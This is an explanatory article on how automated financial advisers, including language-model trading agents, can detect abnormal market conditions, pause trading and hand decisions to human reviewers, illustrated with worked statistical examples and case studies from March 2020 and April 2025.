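# Automated financial advisers in abnormal markets: detecting unreliable advice, pausing trades and handing over to human reviewers

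## What automated advisers do and why unusual conditions defeat them

An automated financial adviser is software that recommends investments or manages a client's portfolio with little or no human involvement in each decision. The first commercial services, from firms such as Betterment and Wealthfront, appeared in the United States between about 2008 and 2012. They gave people with small savings a cheap, diversified portfolio, which had usually required a human adviser and a larger balance. The price is low because nobody checks each trade, and on most days nobody needs to. But on a day the designers didn't plan for, the software keeps trading by the same rules or model, and thousands of clients may lose money before a person looks. A safer system would detect such a day, stop the riskier part of its work and pass decisions to people.

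### Two kinds of adviser

Robo-advisers, the older and more common kind of automated adviser, follow fixed portfolio rules. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) describes a sequence that hardly varies between firms. The client answers a questionnaire about finances, goals, time horizon and tolerance for risk, and an algorithm assigns a risk category. Each category has a model portfolio of exchange-traded funds, which hold many securities and trade on an exchange like a single share. The mix of funds comes from modern portfolio theory, a method for finding the highest expected return at a given level of risk.

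From then on the software works unattended. It invests deposits as they arrive and rebalances the portfolio by selling assets that have grown beyond their target share and buying those that have fallen below it. On some American platforms it also harvests tax losses. It sells a holding that has lost value, so that the client can set the loss against taxable gains, and buys a similar one to keep the money invested.

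In a language-model adviser, a large language model produces the advice or the trades. Feng, Li and Liu (2025), in *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation*, gave generative models a mainly conversational role, explaining portfolios to clients, and left the allocation of money to quantitative models. That division has since weakened. In May 2026 the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents, programs in which a language model uses outside tools to carry out a task, to a dedicated trading account. According to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026), a customer can tell the agent to build a diversified portfolio from scratch, and some customers use theirs for rebalancing, which is a robo-adviser's job. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* tells customers that all investment decisions are theirs, but also that an agent can trade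 without their confirmation if told to do so. A customer may therefore be responsible for a trade they learn about only afterwards.

Robo-advisers still hold far more money than agent-run accounts, by the firms' own figures. Betterment reported in mid-2026 that it managed over $70 billion for more than a million customers. Robinhood's managed-portfolio service, Strategies, had over 285,000 customers and $1.6 billion, according to the company's report on the first quarter of 2026, *Revenues up 15% year-over-year to $1.07 billion*. Agent-run accounts are newer and smaller, but their number is growing. The Information reported in early July that Robinhood had more than 70,000 of them, against a customer base of 27.7 million. Robinhood announced nearly 100,000 with its second-quarter results, holding a little over $100 million in total, or roughly $1,000 each. The company's count had passed 150,000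 by the end of September, with nearly 30 million tool queries a day, according to TradingPedia's *Robinhood Rallies on AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (2026). These counts are a better measure of interest than of money at risk, because an open account may be inactive and a tool query is usually not a trade. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that the company was offering agents to millions of users, with a choice between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

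### One rule, 100,000 accounts

A hypothetical robo-adviser manages 100,000 accounts of $10,000 each. Each account holds its target mix of 60% stocks and 40% bonds, and the software rebalances an account when its stock share falls below 55% or rises above 65%.

If bond prices don't change, stocks must fall about 18.5% before the rule triggers a trade. Suppose they fall 20%. The $6,000 in stocks becomes $4,800, the bonds are still worth $4,000, and the stock share is 54.5%. To get back to 60%, the software sells $480 of bonds and buys $480 of stocks. It does the same for every account that was at its target when the fall began, so the adviser sends out orders to buy up to $48 million of stocks, perhaps all within the hour.

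The rule makes sense because it keeps the client's risk near the level chosen at the start and triggers purchases after a fall, when people may be too afraid to buy. But all 100,000 purchases follow from a single decision, which the firm made when it wrote the rule, so they will all be poor purchases if that decision is a poor one on the day.

### Volatility shocks and liquidity shocks

Volatility is the typical size of price changes, which analysts usually measure as the standard deviation of returns. A volatility shock is a sudden jump in it. For example, suppose stocks normally have a daily volatility of 1%. If returns followed a bell curve, a move of more than 3% in either direction would happen about once in 370 trading days. Large moves are more common than this even in calm markets, because real returns include more extreme values than a bell curve predicts. If volatility rises to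 4% a day, a move of more than 3% happens nearly every second day.

Several of the invented adviser's assumptions fail at this point. The firm matched the 60/40 mix to clients with a moderate tolerance for risk, expecting a $10,000 account to typically gain or lose about $60 a day from its stocks, but that figure is now $240. The firm also chose its 5-point band expecting accounts to cross it rarely. Crossing it takes an 18.5% fall in stocks if bonds hold steady. A fall that large within a month is about four standard deviations when stocks typically move 1% a day, but only slightly more than one when they move 4%.

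Prices also become outdated faster. A stock index typically moves about 0.16% in ten minutes on a normal trading day and about 0.64% after the shock, so an order the software calculates from a ten-minute-old price may be the wrong size when it reaches the market.

Liquidity is the ease of trading a useful amount near the current price. In a liquidity shock, the people and firms normally ready to trade either withdraw or offer much worse terms. This widens the bid-ask spread, which is the gap between the best price a buyer offers and the best price a seller will accept. The invented adviser's stock fund might ordinarily be quoted at $99.99 bid and $100.01 asked. Selling $480 of one fund and buying $480 of another then costs the client about 10 cents. At $99 and $101, the same trades cost $9.60, and the total across all accounts rises from roughly $10,000 to nearly $1 million.

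Even that assumes enough shares are available at the quoted price. If sellers offer 1,000 shares at $101, another 1,000 at $103 and 1,000 more at $108, a market order (an instruction to buy at whatever price is on offer) for 3,000 shares costs an average of $104 a share. A limit order, which sets a worst acceptable price, avoids this but may go unfilled. The software might then sell a client's bonds but fail to buy the stocks, leaving the client with cash that no one chose to hold.

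Wide spreads are an even greater problem for tax-loss harvesting, because the trades can cost more than the tax benefit. A $200 loss at a 15% tax rate is worth $30 to the client, but selling $4,000 of one fund and buying $4,000 of another at the wide spread costs about $80. A harvesting rule that checks only whether a loss exists would still trigger these trades.

A liquidity shock breaks the assumption that the client can trade at the price on the screen. It need not come with large price moves. When a bond stops trading, its last price stays where it was, so the data can look calm. More often, liquidity and price shocks arrive together, because a dealer who fears that prices will jump before he can resell asks for a wider margin. During the Flash Crash of May 2010, nearly a trillion dollars of value briefly disappeared from American markets. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or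 Market Crashers*, cite this as a sign of how small algorithmic reactions can cascade. They worry that builders of language-model advisers copy a few designs that draw on the same models and news, so one shock reaches many agents at once. In their simulated market, agents that sold when prices fell made a crash deeper. A simulation cannot establish that today's small accounts would do this to a real exchange, but it gives a reason to doubt another assumption of the rebalancing rule, that an adviser's trades do not move prices.

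### Unfamiliar inputs and changed relations

Statisticians call an input out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data on which a model was built or tested. The client can be the source of such an input as easily as the market. For example, a model built on salaried savers is poorly matched to a 24-year-old with no income and a $2 million injury settlement that must last her lifetime. A robo-adviser may be unable to detect that her case is unusual, because two very different people can give the same answers to a dozen questions. Gamba and colleagues report audits of commercial platforms which found that questionnaires were often short and that some answers had no observable effect on the risk category.

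Covariate shift is a change in the overall distribution of inputs, P(x), rather than a single unusual input. The relation between the inputs x and the outcome y, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, a model that estimates trading costs from volatility and order size may have been trained on years when daily volatility never exceeded 2%. If volatility reaches 4%, the same relation may still hold, but the model has no examples at that level and has to extrapolate. More training data from turbulent periods would fix this.

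Under concept shift, P(y | x) changes, though the inputs may look ordinary. Many balanced portfolios rely on bonds holding steady or gaining when stocks fall. Suppose that over a year stocks lose 18% and bonds 13%, roughly what happened in the United States in 2022. The invented adviser's $10,000 account falls to $8,400, but its stock share is 58.6%, well inside the band, so the rule does nothing. That may be the right response, but bonds have not offset the stock losses as the 60/40 mix assumed, and the rule cannot detect this because it checks only the stock share. Old data do not help as they do with covariate shift, because they describe a relation that no longer holds.

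### Noise and ignorance

A bad month is not in itself evidence that an adviser has stopped working. If a model forecasts an average stock return of 0.5% for next month, with a standard deviation of 4.5%, a loss of 6% or worse should occur about one month in 13. A client who suffers that loss has experienced random market variation, which the model estimated correctly and which more data would not remove. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty.

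Now suppose that the government shuts the stock exchange for a week and nobody knows on what terms it will reopen. The same model may still produce 0.5% and 4.5%, but very little evidence now supports those figures, because the model's data contain no such week. This uncertainty comes from ignorance and is called epistemic uncertainty. Relevant experience could in principle reduce it.

The width of a forecast's range is therefore a poor guide to its reliability. A model can produce a narrow range even when conditions are far outside those covered by its data, while a wide range may accurately reflect a noisy market. Whether a change in the market makes forecasts unreliable also depends on the model. If volatility rises from 1% to 4%, a model that treats volatility as fixed will fail, but one that re-estimates it every day may widen its range and remain correct.

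Ignorance of current market conditions is a better reason for an automated adviser to stop trading than noise is. Noise is normal in investing, and an adviser that stopped after every large loss would skip the purchases that rebalancing is meant to make.

A robo-adviser cannot distinguish unusual market conditions from ordinary ones unaided. It makes no forecast when it trades. It calculates the share of the account held in stocks and checks whether that share is within set limits, such as 55% and 65%. People at the firm relied on forecasts when they chose the portfolio, but the robo-adviser's orders include no measure of confidence. A language-model adviser can express confidence in any answer, and it may sound as sure about a market with no precedent as about a routine deposit. The evidence is mixed on how well such models can identify questions they can't answer reliably.

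Firms also cannot count on clients to catch the error. Gamba and colleagues cite research finding that the explanations European rules require of automated systems sometimes raised users' trust without improving their understanding. They also describe investors who had held only stocks before joining a platform and then stayed at its default of 50%. People who accept a default so different from their earlier habits seem unlikely to challenge a single trade in a crisis.

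### Giving up functions in order

Engineers use the term graceful degradation for giving up functions in a planned order as conditions worsen, while keeping the essential ones. When mains power fails, some lifts use a battery to reach the nearest floor and open their doors. They stop normal service, but passengers can get out. For an automated adviser, the essential functions are probably routine ones, such as keeping accurate records and letting clients withdraw their money, while tax-loss harvesting can be postponed.

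The process starts with detection, in which a monitor runs beside the adviser and compares current conditions with the operating domain, the stated set of conditions in which the adviser is designed to work. In the invented adviser, the monitor might signal when the stock fund's spread passes some limit. Lowering that limit catches more bad trades but also causes more false alarms, which are signals on days when the adviser is working properly.

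After detecting a signal, the system must decide which actions and which clients the signal affects. For example, a wide spread in a bond fund is no reason to delay a deposit that goes entirely into stocks. In some cases the system should defer, which means sending the case to a person instead of acting on it.

Then the adviser pauses the affected actions and enters a fallback mode, a simpler and more restricted way of operating. But a client whose $480 purchase waits until Thursday misses any recovery on Wednesday. When Betterment suspended trading for part of a day in 2016, it had to defend the choice to its customers.

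The next step is the hand-off, which transfers a decision to a person along with the information needed to make it. At five minutes an account, one person would need more than 8,000 hours, about four years of full-time work, to review all 100,000 accounts. In a market-wide event, reviewers will therefore have to judge the rule, or groups of similar accounts, and reserve individual review for clients like the 24-year-old with the settlement.

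Restarting is the last step and is easy to neglect. The paused orders are based on old prices, so the software must recalculate them. If it then releases $48 million of purchases as soon as spreads narrow, the spreads may widen again. A cautious firm would restore functions in stages, with the monitor still running and a named person authorised to stop the process.

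## Detecting abnormal market data

The simplest monitors use only market data, such as prices, quotes and the amounts on offer. They need no access to the adviser's model or its clients, so a firm can use the same monitors for a robo-adviser or a language-model adviser. Their weakness is that they can detect an unusual market but not whether the advice given in it is unreliable.

### Checking the data first

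An apparent crash may be a data error. Suppose the invented adviser's data feed shows the stock fund at $50 when it is really trading at $100. The software values each client's $6,000 of stocks at $3,000, calculates a stock share of 43% and buys $1,200 of stocks for every account, or $120 million in total. Once the feed shows the right price again, each account holds 72% in stocks, so the software sells what it just bought. Clients pay trading costs on both trades and gain nothing from them.

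Stale prices are harder to spot because they look like a calm market. If the feed freezes at $100 while stocks fall 20%, the portfolio's calculated stock share stays at 60% and the adviser does nothing. A monitor can measure the age of each quote and check whether a price has stayed the same while the prices of similar funds moved. Acharya and Laarits (2025) also sought to rule out stale prices in *Tariff War Shock and the Convenience Yield of US Treasuries*, which measured how stocks and bonds moved together over five-minute intervals. For the turbulent months, they used the best bid and offer at the end of each interval.

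Software should record a missing price as missing. If it fills the gap with yesterday's price, it creates a stale price. If it treats the gap as zero, it will calculate that the client has no stocks and needs to buy $2,400 of them.

Comparing two feeds catches some of these errors, but the firm has to decide how large a difference to allow. Suppose one feed lags the other by ten minutes and the firm allows a 0.5% difference. On a normal day, a stock index almost never moves that far in ten minutes. If volatility quadruples, more than two comparisons in five will exceed the limit even though both feeds are working normally. A limit that widens with volatility avoids these false alarms. Comparing two feeds still can't show which price is wrong. A third feed helps only if it gets its data from a different supplier.

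Bad inputs can also distort an index that a firm uses as a monitor. The exchange operator Cboe calculates the VIX from option prices to measure how volatile investors expect American stocks to be over the next month. On 5 August 2024 it jumped 180% to almost 66 before the stock market opened, its largest one-day spike. It closed at 38.57, according to *Pre-market trades blamed for record Vix surge*.

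The VIX calculation uses the midpoint between each option's bid and ask. If a bid stays at $1 while the ask rises from $1.20 to $5, the midpoint goes from $1.10 to $3 without any trades. Todorov and Vilkov, in *Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024*, concluded that lopsided widening of this kind probably made the spike worse. BNN Bloomberg's *Volatility pros say record VIX surge on Monday was a head fake* (2024) reported that one option's spread went from 0.02% of the index price to 1%. Cboe accepted that thin trading had played a part but said investors' fears justified the surge, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street's fear gauge spike isn't that surprising in panicked market* (2024). Both views can be partly right, since the closing value of 38.57 is still high. But a rule that paused trading whenever the VIX was above 40 would have triggered a pause before the market opened and lifted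 it by the end of the day. Testing whether such a rule identifies the days on which an adviser actually fails would require comparing those pauses with outcomes.

### Liquidity signals

Liquidity directly affects the cost of a trade. *How Has Treasury Market Liquidity Fared in 2025?* (2025), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, describes three liquidity measures the bank tracks for US government bonds, known as Treasuries. The first two are the bid-ask spread and market depth, which is the average quantity available at the best bid and ask. The third is price impact, which is how far the price moves for every $100 million by which buyers' orders exceed sellers'. The bank estimates price impact each day from one-minute changes in prices and order flow.

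A firm needs to monitor market depth as well as the spread, because dealers can keep their prices unchanged while cutting the quantity they will trade at those prices. In 2022, market depth for two-year Treasury notes was as poor as in March 2020, but spreads were much narrower, according to The DESK's *New York Fed economists see US Treasury liquidity at crisis levels*. Thin depth hardly affects a client selling $480 of bonds, but it does affect an adviser selling $48 million at once, so the adviser's monitor should compare depth with the total of all pending orders.

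Another signal is a gap between the market price of an exchange-traded fund's shares and the fund's net asset value, which is the value of its holdings per share. Specialist trading firms normally keep the two close because they can profit from a gap by exchanging fund shares for the underlying securities. If those firms pull back or can't trade the securities, the gap may persist.

Suppose the adviser's bond fund trades at $97 while its holdings are valued at $100. If $100 is right, a client who sells $480 of bonds gives up about $14. But many bonds trade rarely, so the $100 may be based on prices from before the shock. If so, $97 is the better estimate and the client loses nothing by selling. The gap is a good reason to check before trading, but the adviser can't tell from it which price is right.

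### How unusual is today?

Stocks and bonds can each make a plausible move on a day when the combination is very odd. The Mahalanobis distance captures this in one number. The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis developed it in the 1920s to classify human skulls, and in 2010 Mark Kritzman and Yuanzhen Li applied it to asset returns as an index of financial turbulence. Stöckl and Hanke (2014), in *Financial Applications of the Mahalanobis Distance*, give the squared distance as

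d² = (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

where r is the list of the day's returns, μ is the list of their historical averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each asset varies and how each pair moves together. With one asset, d² is just the square of the number of standard deviations from the average. With two, it becomes

d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

where a and b are the two moves in standard deviations and ρ is the correlation between them.

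In this example, daily returns have standard deviations of 1% for stocks and 0.4% for bonds, a correlation of −0.3 and averages of zero. On one day stocks lose 2.5% and bonds gain 0.8%. Measured in standard deviations, the stock move a is −2.5 and the bond move b is 2, so the squared Mahalanobis distance d² is about 8.0. On another day stocks lose 2.5% and bonds lose 0.8%. These moves are the same size, but d² is about 14.6. If returns follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), d² for two assets exceeds 9.2 on only 1% of days, so a monitor with that threshold flags only the second day. A check that ignored the correlation would add the squares of a and b, get 10.25 both times and flag both days. d² is lower on the first day because bonds usually rise somewhat when stocks fall. A 60/40 portfolio relies on that rise to offset some of its stock losses, and on the second day bonds fell too.

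The choice of historical data matters as much as the formula. *When market boundaries weaken* (2026), a study of links between asset classes, estimates averages and covariances from a rolling window of past days. During a long crisis, crisis days gradually fill that window and the index falls. With fixed estimates from a calm period, the index stays high. For example, if the volatility of two assets quadruples and their correlation stays the same, a monitor that uses the calm-period estimates will signal on about 75% of days.

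Stöckl and Hanke calculated averages and covariances from 2004–2006 data and applied a weighted version of the distance to a mixed portfolio. The readings moved outside their normal range more often from the second half of 2007, and did so repeatedly in January 2008, eight months before Lehman Brothers failed. A firm could treat those readings as an early warning, but if it had paused its adviser in January, it would have had to keep deciding whether to resume trading throughout those eight months.

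### Why the threshold gives too many alarms

The 9.2 threshold comes from the chi-squared distribution, which d² follows when returns are normally distributed. In that case, chance alone causes two or three alarms a year. Real returns cause more because they have more extreme values than a normal distribution, a property known as fat tails. Analysts measure it with excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution. Stöckl and Hanke found that even in the calm years 2004 to 2006, global stocks and global bonds each had an excess kurtosis of about 1.

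Even if the market does not change, that small departure is enough to double the alarms. If the two returns jointly follow a t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal, and have an excess kurtosis of 1, d² exceeds 9.2 on about 2.2% of days, or five or six times a year. With four degrees of freedom, the tails are much heavier and d² exceeds 9.2 on 3.2% of days, or eight times a year.

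Raising the threshold to about 12 in the milder case and to 18 in the heavier one brings the rate back to 1%. At 18, however, the monitor no longer flags the day when stocks and bonds fell together.

A firm can rank each day's index value against past values instead of assuming a distribution. Portfolio Optimizer's *The Turbulence Index* does this for American stocks and long-dated Treasuries from 2002 to early 2023, and classes days above the 80th percentile as turbulent. These days include the 2008 financial crisis, the Covid-19 crash and the period after Russia invaded Ukraine. But with this cut-off, a fifth of days count as turbulent in any sample, however calm, and ranking days against the full sample uses information that a live monitor would not have had.

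### Change points and regimes

Testing each day's distance separately is a weak way to detect a lasting change in how assets move together. Suppose the correlation between stocks and bonds shifts from −0.3 to +0.5 while their volatilities stay the same. If returns are normally distributed, d² now exceeds 9.2 on about 4% of days instead of 1%. This change matters for a 60/40 portfolio, but it produces only about one alarm a month, and each alarm looks like chance when viewed alone.

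Change-point detection combines evidence from many days. In one common method, the monitor keeps a running total. Each day it adds the squared distance (d²) minus 3, and resets the total to zero if the result is negative. In normal conditions d² averages 2 for two assets, so the total keeps returning to zero. If the average rises to 5, the total grows by about 2 a day and passes a limit of 15 after roughly eight days. A lower limit would shorten the delay but produce more false alarms. *Geometric turbulence* (2026) tracks how fast the covariance matrix is changing. Its test strategy halves the stock holding whenever that speed is more than 1.5 standard deviations above its average over the past year.

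Other change-point methods search a complete history for the dates that best divide it into stable periods. They suit research better than live monitoring. Stöckl and Hanke point out that such tests need many observations after a change to detect it, whereas the Mahalanobis distance can be high on the first unusual day.

A regime model assumes that the market switches between a few hidden states, such as calm and crisis, and estimates the probability of each. Suppose daily stock volatility is 1% in the calm state and 3% in the crisis state. Suppose also that a calm day has a 1% chance of being followed by a crisis day, and a crisis day has a 95% chance of being followed by another. If the model starts with a crisis probability of 2% and stocks fall 3%, the probability rises to 27%, because a fall of that size is about 18 times as likely in a crisis. A second 3% fall raises it to 87%. If stocks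 instead move only 0.5% on the second day, the probability drops to 12%. Waiting for the second day delays detection but filters out many isolated shocks.

Recognising a crisis is much easier than predicting one. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, fitted a two-state model to 25 years of daily data on ten stock indices. A classifier could separate the calm days from the crisis days almost perfectly, but this was an easy test because its inputs, returns and volatility, had also defined the two states. Poudel then tried to predict how much forecasting models would deteriorate over the next two years as the share of crisis days changed. The predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with the deterioration when they used the actual future share, but only 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero, when they used the preceding eight years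 of data. Designers should therefore expect an automated adviser to detect a crisis only after it has begun.

### Adding central-bank text

Some market changes begin with an announcement. In *Enhancing Regime Shift Detection Using Unstructured Data*, Yi, Mehra and colleagues (2026) tested whether central-bank documents help detect these changes. They paired minutes from 120 meetings of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee between 2010 and 2024 with daily data on 14 variables, including Treasury yields, inflation measures and the VIX.

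A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each set of minutes with the one before and proposed a date whenever it found a major change of policy. A statistical test then checked each proposal against the market data. It fitted a model that predicts all 14 variables from the previous day's values, once to the whole period from 90 days before the date to 90 days after, and once to each side separately. The test statistic was

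LR = 2(ℓ_before + ℓ_after − ℓ_whole)

where ℓ is the log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits. Two models always fit at least as well as one, so the researchers compared the result with 500 artificial datasets that contained no break.

A statistical detector also proposed dates from the market data, and the language model accepted those that the surrounding minutes could plausibly explain. The system then merged the two lists.

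The researchers scored the results against 26 known policy changes. Another language model had suggested the list, and the researchers verified each event in official records. A detection counted as correct if it fell within 90 days of an event. Precision is the share of detections that match an event. F1 balances precision against the share of events found, and F2 gives more weight to the share of events found, on the view that missing a change is worse than raising a false alarm.

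| Method | Events found (of 26) | Precision | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text proposals, checked against data | 20 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Binary segmentation, data only | 17 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| PCMCI, data only | 9 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Text and PCMCI combined | 23 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Binary segmentation, which repeatedly splits the history where a split most improves the fit, was the best of four data-only detectors. PCMCI estimates which variables help to predict which others and signals when that pattern changes. It scored poorly alone but found events that text analysis had not detected, such as the interest-rate rise soon after Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. The combined system performed better but made more false detections, seven out of 30. Yi and colleagues judged all seven to be early signs or smaller policy changes, but only after seeing the results.

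The most common detection delay was zero days, which means only that the system dated a past event correctly. The statistical test needs 90 days of later data, so it could not have confirmed the emergency measures of 15 March 2020 until mid-June. The Federal Reserve also normally publishes its minutes three weeks after a meeting, but most of the study's dates match the meeting itself. Claude was trained after these events and may have recognised them. The test also did little filtering, since every text proposal passed it easily.

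The method is therefore better suited to slow decisions than to stopping trades at short notice. A firm might use it to review every few months whether bonds still offset stocks. The firm would need other signals for changes that start in the market, because those don't appear in central-bank documents beforehand.

### March 2020 and April 2025

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the usual flight from stocks into long-dated Treasuries broke down within days. In Liberty Street Economics' five-day averages for the ten-year note, volatility peaked around 11 March, the bid-ask spread around 16 March and price impact around 17 March. Depth had already fallen sharply by 13 March, according to Macro Hive's summary of Federal Reserve research. A monitor could have raised an alert well before any of these peaks, but one that tracked only liquidity would have received its strongest signal several days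 after volatility peaked.

American stocks lost about a third of their value between mid-February and late March, far more than the 18.5% fall that triggers the invented adviser's rebalancing rule when bonds hold steady. The rule would have sold bonds while the bond market was in trouble. Three of the data-only detectors that Yi and colleagues tested date the break to 28 February, which would have been early enough to help, but they found that date by searching the full history. PCMCI dates it to nine days after the emergency measures.

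The signals came faster in April 2025, and it is harder to say whether acting on them would have helped. On 2 April President Trump announced higher tariffs than investors expected, and price impact in Treasuries jumped the same day. The ten-year yield fell at first, then rose from about 3.9% to 4.5% in roughly two days (Liberty Street Economics, *Treasury Market Liquidity Since April 2025*, 2026). A rise that large cuts the price of a ten-year note by nearly 5%. The orders waiting near the best prices in long-dated Treasury futures shrank from about $500 million on 7 April to between $250 million and $300 million on 9 April (The DESK, *Eighty percent of liquidity disappeared from long bond future post 2 April*, 2025).

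Monitors that use closing prices would have missed part of this. On 7 April a false rumour of a tariff pause sent stocks up and down by about $2 trillion, yet the S&P 500 closed only 0.2% lower, as FXStreet's *Whiplash on Wall Street* (2025) described. Two days later a real pause produced a 9.6% gain, the largest in 44 years by the measure in SimCorp's *Equity Risk Monitor Highlights* (2025). The turbulence index rises on unusually good days as well as bad ones, and with the invented adviser's figures, the 9.6% gain alone gives a squared distance of at least 92.

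The relation between stocks and bonds changed too quickly for the usual measures. Acharya and Laarits found that the correlation within the trading day was close to −1 on 3 April and +0.5 on 11 April. The standard calculation, which uses 30 days of daily returns, did not reveal the days on which stocks and bonds moved together. Five-minute data from trading hours miss overnight changes. On 7 and 8 April they still showed bonds offsetting stocks, although both lost value over the two days, partly overnight.

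Whether these were false alarms depends on what the firm wanted to detect. The market was certainly abnormal, but Yung (2025) reported in *Treasury Market Trading Stayed Orderly In April* that the Federal Reserve judged trading to have remained orderly. Liquidity was about as poor as volatility would predict, so a spread alarm and a volatility alarm would largely have detected the same event. If bonds held steady, the S&P 500's fall of just over 11% would have left the stock share at about 57% in an account that started at its target. That is inside the invented adviser's band, so there would have been no rebalancing trade to stop. A general pause would still have delayed investing new deposits, and a client whose $1,000 stayed in cash through 9 April would have missed a gain of about $58 on the $600 meant for stocks.

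The signals also returned towards normal at different speeds. Treasury spreads narrowed soon after the tariff pause. But State Street's *Global Tail Risk Score* (2025) reports that a tail-risk score combining a turbulence index with a measure of systemic risk was still elevated, at 68%, on 5 June, when world stocks were 12% higher than a year earlier. An adviser that waited for that score to return to normal would have stayed out of the market for at least two months, through much of the recovery.

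## Measuring the uncertainty of a model's forecasts

Market monitors can show that conditions are unusual, but a model may still forecast well in them. A firm can check this more directly by estimating how wrong the model's next forecast is likely to be. The invented adviser makes no forecast when it rebalances, so suppose the firm adds a model that predicts the stock fund's return on the next trading day, and holds back orders when the likely error is too large. The methods below need numerical forecasts, so measuring the uncertainty of a language model's text requires other methods.

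### Disagreement among models

An ensemble is a group of models that forecast the same quantity. The firm might train five models on different samples of its historical data and give each model the same current inputs. The average of their predictions is the forecast, and the spread is the measure of uncertainty. On one day the models predict returns of −0.05%, 0%, 0.05%, 0.10% and 0.15%. On another they predict −1.5%, −0.7%, 0.05%, 0.8% and 1.6%. The average is 0.05% both times, but the standard deviation rises from 0.08 to 1.2 percentage points.

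This spread reflects gaps in the models' training data more than random variation in returns. The models' forecasts tend to differ more when the training data contain fewer similar examples. Random variation adds little to the spread because none of the models is designed to predict it.

The method assumes that the models make different mistakes. If each model's error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the expected variance of the forecasts around their average is

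σ²(1 − ρ)

If several models' forecasts are typically wrong by 2 percentage points and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the forecasts will typically differ from their average by only about 0.6 points. A shock can raise this correlation. For example, five models that learned from the same decades of data, in which bonds usually rose when stocks fell, will all be wrong when that pattern stops holding. Close agreement is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is safe to act on, although wide disagreement is still a good reason to pause trades.

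A firm can also estimate this kind of uncertainty for a single model. In *The Uncertainty of Machine Learning Predictions in Asset Pricing*, Liao, Neuhierl and colleagues (2025) derived a formula for the standard error of a neural network's forecast of expected returns. They also proposed a bootstrap, which repeats an estimate on resampled data to see how much it varies. An investment rule that took less risk where the forecasts were less certain performed better on data the model had not seen. This result supports using the estimates in general, but it does not show whether they are reliable in a crash.

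### A second model for the errors

Another approach is to train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors. It might use volatility, spreads and recent returns to predict that day's error, such as 0.8% in a calm market and 2.4% in a turbulent one. Researchers have also tried this on models that rank shares.

In *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals*, Oancea (2026) used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate a forecasting model's errors on 48 economic and financial series, and widened the forecast intervals where the forest predicted larger errors. Replacing the forest's estimates with a constant made the interval score, which penalises both width and misses, 11.9% worse on average. The average gap between intended and actual coverage rose only from 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points,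 so the forest helped mainly by making the intervals wider where they needed to be.

A random forest trained on a model's past errors can predict large errors only if they recur in recognisable conditions. It averages errors from past days, so it can't predict one larger than any in its training data. The first day of an unprecedented crash may therefore get the same error estimate as the worst day on record. If the relation between inputs and outcomes changes while the inputs look ordinary, the estimate won't rise.

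The estimates will also be too low if the second model learns from the errors the first model makes on its own training data, because those errors are usually smaller than its errors on new data. A separate calibration step can correct the overall level of the estimates.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to build an interval that should contain a stated share of outcomes, called the coverage rate. It works with any forecasting model. The firm takes days that it did not use to fit the model and records how far each forecast was from the outcome. For 90% coverage with 99 recorded errors, it uses the 90th smallest. If that error is 1.64 percentage points, the interval for tomorrow is the forecast plus or minus that amount.

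The method assumes that the past errors and tomorrow's error are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 errors is equally likely. Tomorrow's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The errors don't need to follow a bell curve.

After a market shock, the next day's forecast error is likely to be among the model's largest. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%, the actual value falls outside an interval of ±1.64% around the forecast on one day in ten. If the standard deviation jumps to 4%, it falls outside the same interval on about two days in three.

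Some changes do less damage than this. In Oancea's simulations, 90% intervals covered 89.9% of outcomes under covariate shift, but only 42.4% under concept shift. Covariate shift can be just as harmful if the model makes larger errors on the new inputs, which it did not do in these simulations.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Plain conformal prediction keeps the same intended miss rate every day. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed changing it after each outcome:

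new alpha = alpha + gamma × (target − miss)

Alpha is the miss rate used to build the next interval, and a lower alpha gives a wider interval. The target is the miss rate the firm wants in the long run. Miss equals 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. Gamma controls the size of each adjustment. With a target of 0.1 and a gamma of 0.05, a miss lowers alpha by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005.

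In this example, the forecast is always zero, and past errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%. For simplicity, new errors are not added to the record.

| Day | Alpha | Interval | Return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | ±1.64% | −3.0% | Miss |
| 2 | 0.055 | ±1.92% | −2.5% | Miss |
| 3 | 0.010 | ±2.58% | −4.0% | Miss |
| 4 | −0.035 | Infinite | +2.0% | Hit |

At an alpha of 0.010, the interval must be wide enough to cover 99% of past errors. At an alpha of −0.035, it would have to cover 103.5%, which is impossible, so the method returns an infinite interval. An infinite interval is useless as a forecast, but a firm can treat it as a signal to stop trading on the model.

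The signal is fairly rare in normal conditions. If each interval misses at exactly the rate alpha, alpha falls below zero about once in 370 trading days, or every year and a half. If volatility suddenly quadruples, the chance of three straight misses is about 22%, and alpha has a 50% chance of being negative by the end of the fourth day.

The interval is less useful for deciding when to restart the model. Every outcome falls inside an infinite interval, so every day counts as a hit, and alpha rises from −0.035 to zero in seven days however bad the forecasts are. A firm that waited only for the interval to become finite could restart a model that was still failing, so it should also keep checking the forecast errors.

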